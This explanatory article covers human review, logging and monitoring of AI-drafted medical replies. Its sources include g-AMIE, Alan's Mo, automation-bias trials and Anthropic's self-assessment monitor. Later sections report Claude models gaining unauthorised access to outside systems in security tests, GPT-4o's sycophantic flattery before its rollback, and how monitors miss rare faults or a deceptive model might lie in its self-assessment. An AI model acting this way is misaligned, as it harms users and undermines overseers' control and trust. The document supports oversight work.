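Patients often ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may answer. A separate *guardrail agent* therefore checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the agent finds advice specific to that patient, it rewrites the reply. Google limited the agent to three rewrites per turn to avoid long delays.

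After the interview, g-AMIE writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient. The doctor reads both on a review screen, edits them if necessary, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system with actors playing patients in 60 invented cases. Each actor played the same case three times, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two control groups. The first group was 20 early-career doctors, and the second was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. More experienced doctors then reviewed all the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and independent doctors judged the results.

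| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Messages the reviewer accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first, as judged by a language model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Cases where the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

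The 90% figure means that a rater found possible advice, but no definite breach, in six of g-AMIE's 60 conversations, despite the guardrail agent. It is hard to decide what counts as advice, and three raters who labelled earlier AMIE conversations agreed only 80% of the time. The comparison with the clinicians is weaker evidence, because the workflow was designed for an AI system and the clinicians had no training in it.

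The acceptance rate doesn't show that the reviewers made good decisions. Independent doctors judged the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In another 43.3%, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly.

Reviewers' edits lowered the quality of the diagnosis in 13 of the 60 cases (21.7%) and raised it in four. Part of this may be regression to the mean, since g-AMIE's diagnoses were already strong and had more room to get worse. Reviewers also made changes that the diagnostic ratings didn't measure, such as removing invented details and telling patients when to seek urgent care. Even so, an operator can't assume that *e*, the chance of spoiling a good draft, is close to zero.

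Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. The saving is uncertain because the two times come from separate studies. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer. If a full consultation takes 20 minutes, a 40% saving still leaves 12 minutes of review, more than the two minutes a pharmacist might spend on a three-sentence draft.

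### Supervising the conversation live

The French health insurer Alan has used near-live supervision with real patients. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes Mo, a chatbot in the company's medical advice service. A doctor has to rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes and can hide a message or take over the conversation. At the end, the doctor reviews the whole conversation and checks in with the patient. Alan switches Mo off for psychological emergencies.

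Over three weeks in 2024, Mo handled 298 complete conversations. Doctors rated 95% of them good or excellent and none dangerous overall. However, a patient can read a message and act on it before the doctor hides it. Review within fifteen minutes may be soon enough for a question about a rash, but not for one about how many tablets to take now.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) supervised AMIE more closely at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses, presenting them as topics to discuss with their clinician.

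A doctor watched every chat through a shared screen and had to stop it if someone was at immediate risk of harm, if the conversation seriously distressed the patient, if AMIE's replies could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After the chat, the same doctor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats but spoke up about three. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming.

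Supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, so the formula for clean cases gives an upper limit of about 3% on the share that need stopping, assuming the supervisors noticed every problem. A clinic that handled 10,000 such chats a year could still have up to 300 that needed stopping. The patients were also at lower risk than the general public, because clinic staff had screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and those seeking mental health help. Patients knew a doctor was watching, so they may have behaved differently.

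AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 88 of the 98 cases where the patient attended the appointment, and ranked it first in 55. Blinded doctors found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and those of the clinicians who saw the patients, but they rated the clinicians' treatment plans as more practical and better value.

Live supervision was a cautious choice for a first trial, but it would be expensive as a routine service. A doctor had to supervise each chat from start to finish, and another clinician still had to see the patient. Supervisors also had to help some patients with logins, microphones and screen sharing. Of the 114 patients who started, seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the study's rules, and five because the system failed.

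### What the reviewer needs to see

A pharmacist can't tell whether the draft "One or two ibuprofen tablets will do no harm" is safe to send without the patient's question, his prescription list, the leaflet passages and the reason the gate sent her the draft. The claim filter's flags can direct her attention, but they shouldn't replace the sources, because the reason given for a flag may be wrong, as it often was with GANDR.

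Google designed g-AMIE's review screen with ten doctors, who each spent part of an hour-long interview sketching the screen they wanted. All ten wanted the standard layout for medical notes, which separates what the patient reports, any measurements, the likely diagnosis and the plan. They also wanted to read the original conversation and edit the note.

The finished screen shows the patient's main complaint at the top, the conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. Keeping the conversation beside the note lets the doctor catch omissions in the note. In one case, g-AMIE's note omitted pain in the upper right abdomen and wrongly listed an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

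Seven of the reviewing doctors described problems after the trial. They found editing mentally demanding, partly because the same note had to serve patients, other clinicians and billing staff. They wanted bullet points instead of long paragraphs, and a label showing whether the case came from a clinic or an emergency department. They also found the choice between sending the message and requesting a follow-up too narrow, because sometimes the right action was to phone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance.

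The material must also arrive when the reviewer has time to read it. In the Boston study, clinicians were supposed to receive AMIE's transcript and summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to review either. Staff sent the documents by email because AMIE had no connection to the clinic's records system. The missed reviews didn't delay AMIE's messages, which patients had already read, but if the messages had needed approval first, those patients would have been left waiting.

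### Too many requests for approval

People may stop reading approval requests if they get too many. The software developer Simon Willison raised this concern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), when developers were first connecting language models to email and other tools. He called human approval the best defence then available against an assistant that follows malicious instructions, but doubted it would work. Assistants are meant to save people tedious work, he argued, and users who had to approve every action would soon learn to click "OK" without looking.

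Later figures from Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, partly support him. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users avoided the requests altogether by starting with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

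Most of the actions were probably safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users may also have rejected plans because they wanted different software, rather than because they had spotted a danger. But when Anthropic planted dangerous commands among the requests, testers approved most of them. In August 2026, the company began making an automated check the default, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

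Willison was also nervous about approving low-risk actions automatically, because attackers look for dangerous actions that a system will score as safe. This risk is smaller for a clinic whose assistant only answers questions than for one whose assistant can change appointments or order medicines.

Sending more drafts to a pharmacist can reduce the number of bad ones caught. Suppose a clinic sends her 1,000 drafts a month, including 50 bad ones, and she catches 90% of the bad ones, or 45. The clinic then lowers its threshold for review and sends her 2,000 drafts, including 60 bad ones. If she rushes to keep up and her catch rate falls to 60%, she catches only 36.

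## How well human reviewers catch errors

The pharmacist's catch rates of 90% and 60% are only illustrations. In one experiment on AI-written replies to patients, doctors caught about a third of the faulty drafts.

### Four planted errors

In an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area worked through a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, and the physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the experiment.

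Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four drafts with errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At that catch rate, the routing rule's threshold for a £500 loss would be about 1.8% instead of 0.67%.

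Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four others must therefore have edited each draft but left the error in. An operator who counts every edited draft as checked would overestimate how much checking reviewers do.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use. A clinic can't use its reviewers' confidence to judge whether they are catching errors.

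The sample is small, so if 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share of similar physicians who would miss it could plausibly be from 41% to 85%. Even 41% is far too high for a clinic that treats a physician's approval as proof that the draft was checked. But all 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have overlooked the same dangers when writing their own replies.

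Reviewers in a clinic might do better or worse than those in the experiment. A doctor answering a real patient has more at stake and may know the patient's history. But more than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment were faulty, and Biro and colleagues suspect that the physicians became less watchful because the rest were sound. If faulty drafts are rarer in a clinic, doctors there may be even less watchful.

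### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms, both familiar from aviation. People act on wrong advice, and they overlook problems the machine has not flagged. A pharmacist reviewing a draft could do both, accepting a wrong dose because the model wrote it and skimming over an error in another sentence because the claim filter passed it.

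*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested whether bad advice causes mistakes. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. The other half received good advice, for comparison.

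Physicians with the altered recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the three faulty cases accounted for all of it, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower.

All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. The training may have helped, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison, but it did not fully protect the physicians from being misled. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

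Experience helps reviewers somewhat in catching errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

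Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to verify. A pharmacist can check a dose against a leaflet in seconds, but may have to read a patient's whole record to check whether a medicine suits them.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial in real clinics. Researchers did little better than chance when they tried to tell, from doctors' notes alone, which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot. But these doctors saw the patients and wrote their own notes, whereas a reviewer starts from a finished reply.

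### When citations mislead the reviewer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors use citations, which are meant to make an answer easier to check. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question unaided, then saw an AI assistant's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the assistant's answer and could then change their own.

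The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. The table shows the cases where a physician and the assistant disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support the assistant | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, physician wrong: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
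| Assistant wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the assistant was wrong but a passage seemed to support its answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues concluded that the physicians could not reliably tell a passage on the right topic from one that proved the answer.

The lower row covers only 48 decisions, and the direction of causation is uncertain. Physicians judged the passages after seeing the assistant's answer, so those who found a wrong answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources. This experiment doesn't contradict that result, because it didn't include answers without citations. Citations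 could help on average and still mislead when a wrong answer comes with a plausible source.

### Why omissions are hard to spot

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false statements, because there is no claim in the draft to look up. To notice an omission, the reviewer has to work out what a good reply would contain, which takes much of the effort the draft was meant to save.

In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) review studies of software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the notes. They cite findings that 1.47% of note sentences contained invented content and that the notes left out relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences. About 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. That makes 6.5 serious inventions per 1,000 note sentences and 5.8 serious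 omissions per 1,000 transcript sentences. Since a transcript is usually longer than the notes, a consultation may well produce more serious omissions than serious inventions.

Human review can work well on other kinds of error. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that misheard words often look wrong on the page, which makes them easier to spot than a language model's smoothly written mistakes.

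AI-drafted replies to patients often omit questions that a clinician would ask. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared clinicians' replies at a US hospital system with drafts from several models. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2% of drafts. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies.

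Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) gives an example from the same study. A 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she still felt sick. The draft suggested changes to her diet, while her physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer could check every sentence in that draft without considering pregnancy.

### Drafted replies in daily use

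Clinicians don't accept every draft an AI tool offers them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system over about ten months. When the AI system showed them a draft reply to a patient, they started from it only 19.4% of the time. The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

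The median reply took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But clinicians passed over about four drafts for each one they used, so the 24-second saving would disappear if they spent more than about six seconds on each unused draft.

Other hospitals had similar experiences. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, including live pilots in which clinicians used 12% to 20% of drafts. In one pilot, use later rose to 35.8%, but clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which came later and covered 35 studies, also found that clinicians used few drafts and edited almost all of those they used.

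Given these figures, Biro's experiment may overstate how many faulty drafts reach patients, because clinicians in daily practice ignore most drafts. But a doctor may reject one draft because it is too long and still miss an error in the next, so use rates don't measure how many errors remain in the replies clinicians send.

Clinicians may also feel less burdened without saving time. Hu and colleagues describe a pilot in which clinicians reported lower workload and less exhaustion, although their reading and writing times did not change. In another pilot, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and wrote longer replies.

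The amount of editing is a poor measure of error too. Seegmiller and colleagues collected about 146,000 conversations, but used 144,000 for training and tested the drafts on a few hundred. A language model estimated how much a clinician would have to change to turn each draft into the clinician's actual reply, but no clinician edited the drafts.

The best models would reduce editing by an estimated 25% to 26%, while using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would reduce it by 24%. This suggests that much of the editing reflects differences between clinicians rather than mistakes in the draft. Edits can also make a draft worse, as some by g-AMIE's reviewers did.

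### Asking reviewers to think first

A reviewer who has already written down her own answer may be less easily swayed by the draft. Researchers call steps like this *cognitive forcing* because they make people think before they can accept the machine's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in single decisions, such steps have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. However, three versions failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

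In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to see an AI system's opinion either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85%, compared with 82% for those who answered first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The advantage was clearer on the final diagnosis and next steps, where those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

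Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, and the AI alone scored about as well as the physicians using it. Physicians had more to gain from following the AI than from resisting it, so the trial provides little evidence about how reviewers handle a bad draft. Chanda's physicians all answered first, yet many still abandoned right answers, so answering first is not enough by itself.

Asking reviewers questions about the draft may work better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's writing plans and drafts. Before deciding whether to accept a draft, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

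Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Combining them with what-if questions may have been no help or even counterproductive. Participants thought the what-if questions were more useful, so a clinic can't rely on its reviewers' preferences to choose a method.

The participants were doing office writing tasks, not medical work, but the method would suit the warfarin question. If the pharmacist were asked on the review screen to list the reply's assumptions about the patient, she might notice the assumption that he has not yet taken any ibuprofen. She corrected this omission in the original example.

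### Warnings, explanations and automated checks

Warnings have also reduced the harm from faulty advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians with AI training. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was the average rating from three models of different families.

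The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the warnings as a package, so it can't show which part helped. The ratings also covered whole recommendations, so the result doesn't establish that highlighting one doubtful sentence in a draft would work. If the three rating models make the same error as the writer, a green light could make the reviewer less careful when she should be suspicious.

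Explanations of an AI's answers only sometimes help reviewers catch errors. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance on the AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice.

The form of the explanation also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment that Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues ran with radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses, while a list of several possible diagnoses made people more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. For a claim about a medicine, the easiest explanation to check is probably the exact sentence from the leaflet, shown beside the claim.

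Software can also check a draft for errors before the reviewer opens it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had a language model check drafts from a hospital's messaging system, giving it up to five similar past messages and the clinicians' replies with each draft. A physician then checked 100 of the drafts and found errors in 57. The sample deliberately included extra drafts that the model had flagged, so the error rate among all drafts was probably lower.

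With the past replies, the software found 58% of the specific errors the physician identified, and 44% of the errors it reported were real. Without those replies, the figures were 29% and 23%. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the flags helped reviewers send better replies. Reviewers may start to ignore the flags if they learn that most are wrong, or skim unflagged drafts if they trust the flags.

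### Second readers and planted tests

A second reader can catch errors that the first one misses. Biro's results give a rough idea of the gain, although no one in that experiment worked in pairs. Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the child's ketoacidosis. If two of the 20, picked at random, had reviewed the draft without seeing each other's work, the chance that both missed it would be:

Both miss = 15/20 × 14/19 ≈ 55%

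A second reader would therefore reduce the chance of missing this error from 75% to 55%, but would roughly double the cost of review. For an error that 13 physicians missed, the chance would fall from 65% to 41%. The gain would be smaller if the readers relied on each other, as the bank clerk and the manager did.

Two readers will often disagree about the same draft. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, physicians rated whether drafts were usable, and their agreement was 0.012 on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A clinic with two readers needs a rule for settling disagreements, such as withholding any draft that either reader considers unsafe.

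The clinic can also measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting faulty drafts in their queue, much as Biro and colleagues did. If a pharmacist catches 20 of 30 planted errors, her observed catch rate is about 67%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 83%. If she catches 200 of 300, the plausible range narrows to between 61% and 72%.

With a catch rate, the clinic can estimate how many real errors got through:

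Errors missed = errors caught ÷ catch rate − errors caught

If the pharmacist caught 40 real errors in a month at a catch rate of two thirds, she probably missed about 20. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, and they should include missing warnings as well as false statements. The tests could also overstate her usual catch rate if they make her more careful. Biro's experiment used planted errors only to measure physicians' performance, so it doesn't show whether regular tests would improve it.

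The release software must recognise every draft that contains a planted error and hold it back even if the reviewer approves it. Otherwise, a pharmacist who misses ten of the 30 planted errors would send ten dangerous replies to patients.

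## Logging, monitoring and correction after release

Filters and reviewers miss errors, so some bad answers will reach patients. The clinic can still limit the harm if it finds those answers quickly and knows who received them, which depends on what its software recorded at the time.

### What the log has to hold

If a patient complains in March about an answer he received in January, asking the assistant the same question again won't show reliably what he was told. The model may write a different draft, and the clinic may have changed a leaflet, the model or a threshold since then. The log therefore has to keep the texts themselves as well as the settings.

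| Entry | What it holds | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The message, any earlier messages the screen used, and the category it chose | Whether the screen misread the question |
| Documents | The passages the model received, the version of each, and anything the retrieval gate withheld | Whether the leaflet was wrong or the search missed the right one |
| Draft | Every version the model wrote, including rewrites | Whether the error came from the model or from a later edit |
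| Versions | The model, system prompt, filters, gate rules and thresholds in use | Whether the clinic has already replaced the faulty part |
| Verdicts | Each check's score, flags and failures, and the rule the gate applied | Whether a check missed the error or the gate disregarded a flag |
| Review | The reviewer's name, what her screen showed, her edits and the time she took | Whether she had what she needed to spot the error |
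| Release | The exact text the patient saw, and when | What the clinic has to correct |

If the sentence about harmless ibuprofen tablets had reached the patient, these entries would show what to repair. If the claim filter passed it, the filter needs improving. If the filter flagged it and the pharmacist left it in, the clinic should look at her screen and her workload.

A log should hold raw transcripts as well as verdicts. When a single setting switched off both the blocking and the flags on Anthropic's contractor conversations, the raw transcripts survived, so the company could search them months later. Constantin reports that staff then read all 62 flagged transcripts that testing did not explain, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from deliberate safety tests.

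Staff can handle a complaint by searching the log for the patient, but they must also be able to search it by leaflet version to trace everyone affected by a faulty leaflet.

### Searching the log

Nobody can read 100,000 answers a month. Reading a random sample is the simplest alternative, and it gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate. If a pharmacist reads 300 random answers and finds six bad ones, the rate is probably somewhere near 2%. But a random sample is a poor way to find rare faults. If staff read a share *s* of the answers and a fault affects *k* of them:

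Chance of reading at least one = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in an area where monitoring sampled 0.2% of activity. At that rate, a fault that appears in 1,000 transcripts has an 86% chance of turning up in the sample, while one that appears in three has a 0.6% chance.

An operator can look for rare faults by running a classifier over the whole log. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. During security tests, a misconfiguration had connected Claude models to the open internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, which included a fourth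 incident from January. Staff found this set in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents but no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are a small test, since a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

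Searches like these usually produce more flags than people can review, so the operator has to rank them. After release, the ranking should also reflect whether the patient can still avoid the harm. A phone call may still stop a patient from taking a wrong dose sent this morning, so it should rank above an equally wrong dose sent last month.

Some problems only show up when staff look at many conversations together. One patient asking for an early repeat prescription is ordinary, but forty accounts asking in the same words on the same night suggest stolen logins. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes one approach, which it presents as early research. A model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can start from the overall pattern.

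Users' complaints are another source, but a complaint doesn't prove that the answer was wrong. In *Initial testing of the College Parent Guide* (Trager, Hatch and colleagues, 2026), 17 experts tried a chatbot that advises parents about student drinking. Two experts thought at least one reply to a standard question could be harmful, but a small audit found nothing unsafe or inaccurate in the replies they flagged. The clinic should have a pharmacist check a complaint before it changes a leaflet or a rule.

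The clinic should keep reading a random sample of answers even if it has good classifiers and a complaints button, because reviewers working from a queue ranked by classifier score never see the answers that the classifier wrongly scores as safe.

### Self-assessment

Running a large model over every conversation to detect misuse is expensive. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude replies, the system adds a short instruction asking it to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see the instruction or the assessment.

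Claude saves computation by reusing work it has already done. As it processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache, so it only has to process the new instruction and write a few more tokens. A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation from the beginning, often with a long policy as well. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), puts the extra computation at under 2%. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23.7%.

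On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose, for illustration, that the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million, 100 of them high-priority. Self-assessment would flag 780 of the 1,000, including 94 of the 100. It would also flag about 10,000 others, so only about 7% of the flags sent to a review team would match the stronger classifier's.

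That would be far too many false alarms for a filter that blocks answers, but it is tolerable in a monitor that looks for repeated misuse. 凤凰网 reports that the system groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team. An account that keeps making harmful requests is likely to collect several flags even if the monitor misses one request in five. The system has to adjust for account size when it groups flags, because an organisation with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would collect about 100 false flags.

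Anthropic also tested self-assessment as a live block, but it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. It did badly because attackers notice a block, unlike a silent flag, and can then try something else.

The method has found misuse that Anthropic's other tools missed. One business customer's traffic contained more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, according to 凤凰网, and Anthropic reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that harmful content may be entirely new, so detecting misuse is a general task, at which a general model might do well. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers removed all examples of fraud from the training data, and the model still caught at least 80% of the fraud.

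### Context against independence

In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O’Shei (2026) sets out the main objection to self-assessment. If a user has persuaded the model to help with something harmful, the same conversation may persuade it that nothing was wrong. A small external filter may understand the conversation poorly, but the user has had no chance to persuade it. O’Shei expects organisations to use self-assessment alongside fixed controls that the model cannot get around by argument.

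The results so far don't answer this objection. The hard cases are conversations in which the model went along with a harmful request, and the rate on those could be much lower than the overall 78%. The comparison with a stronger classifier also leaves out any harmful conversation that both missed. Such shared misses are likely because Claude learned to write its assessments from examples by another Claude model, Mythos Preview, and would learn to miss what that model misses. A model that deliberately deceived its users could also lie in its assessment.

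Still, self-assessment mostly judges the user's request, while Khullar and colleagues measured leniency towards the model's own work. Self-assessment therefore suits Anthropic's purpose better than the clinic's. The clinic mainly wants to know whether the answer about ibuprofen was wrong, and models tend to judge their own answers too leniently. It could use self-assessment to find patients in distress or people misusing the service, and have a separate checker review the medical answers.

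### Correcting an answer that has gone out

The clinic can delete a message from its app, but the patient may already have read it, sent it to a relative or taken the tablets. Deleting it can make things worse, since the patient may need the wording to explain to a pharmacist what he did. It's better to leave the message in place, mark it clearly as wrong and put the correction beside it.

The number of people to contact grows with every day that a fault goes unnoticed:

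People affected = answers per day × share affected × days until the fault is fixed

If the assistant gives 3,300 answers a day and 1% of them rely on an outdated leaflet, 33 patients receive a bad answer each day. After two weeks, the clinic has about 460 people to contact. It should stop the bad answers before investigating their cause, for instance with a gate rule that sends every draft based on that leaflet to a pharmacist.

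Staff can then use the log to find the recipients and call those at most risk. A useful correction quotes the wrong advice, gives the right advice and explains what to do if the patient has already acted on the error. The clinic also has to replace the leaflet, delete stored answers that relied on it and recheck any claims staff marked as true based on the old leaflet.

If a filter is at fault, the operator can revise it and test the new version on old drafts before switching to it. This test matters because a rule written in haste after one bad answer may block many good ones. Suppose the new version blocks 30 of last month's drafts that the old one passed, and passes 12 that the old one blocked. A pharmacist can read those 42 drafts in an hour or two and judge whether the change helped.

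Filters can improve within days. When Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* tested Claude Fable 5 soon after its release, asking "What is protein?" was enough to switch the user to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question received a normal answer.

Developers have documented several kinds of correction, mostly to their systems rather than to answers that users had already received.

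| Correction | Documented case |
|---|---|
| Telling those affected | Anthropic notified the parties affected by its models' unauthorised access |
| Fixing retrieval | Mușetoiu changed the search after a rule had pushed a matching ticket too far down |
| Changing the system prompt | OpenAI did this as a first response to GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 |
| Updating a filter | Anthropic retrained the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 |
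| Withdrawing a model version | OpenAI returned ChatGPT users to an earlier GPT-4o |

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says that flagged outputs can lead to changes in training and system prompts. For cases where the user is at fault, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes disrupting malicious operations, using the findings to strengthen safeguards and, where appropriate, sharing information with the authorities.

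### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-documented withdrawal came in April 2025, when OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the model as endorsing harmful statements.

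OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a timeline of the episode, which lasted about five days. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the problem was clear from user feedback and internal signals. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

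The results of OpenAI's standard tests before release looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. One probable cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own.

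A release gate might not have helped much, because a safety filter may not flag a single flattering reply, and the reply may contain no factual claim for a claim filter to check. The fault was a shift across many replies, which an operator is more likely to find by comparing samples from before and after an update. A clinic could run 200 logged questions through both versions and have a pharmacist compare the answers without knowing which version produced which answer.

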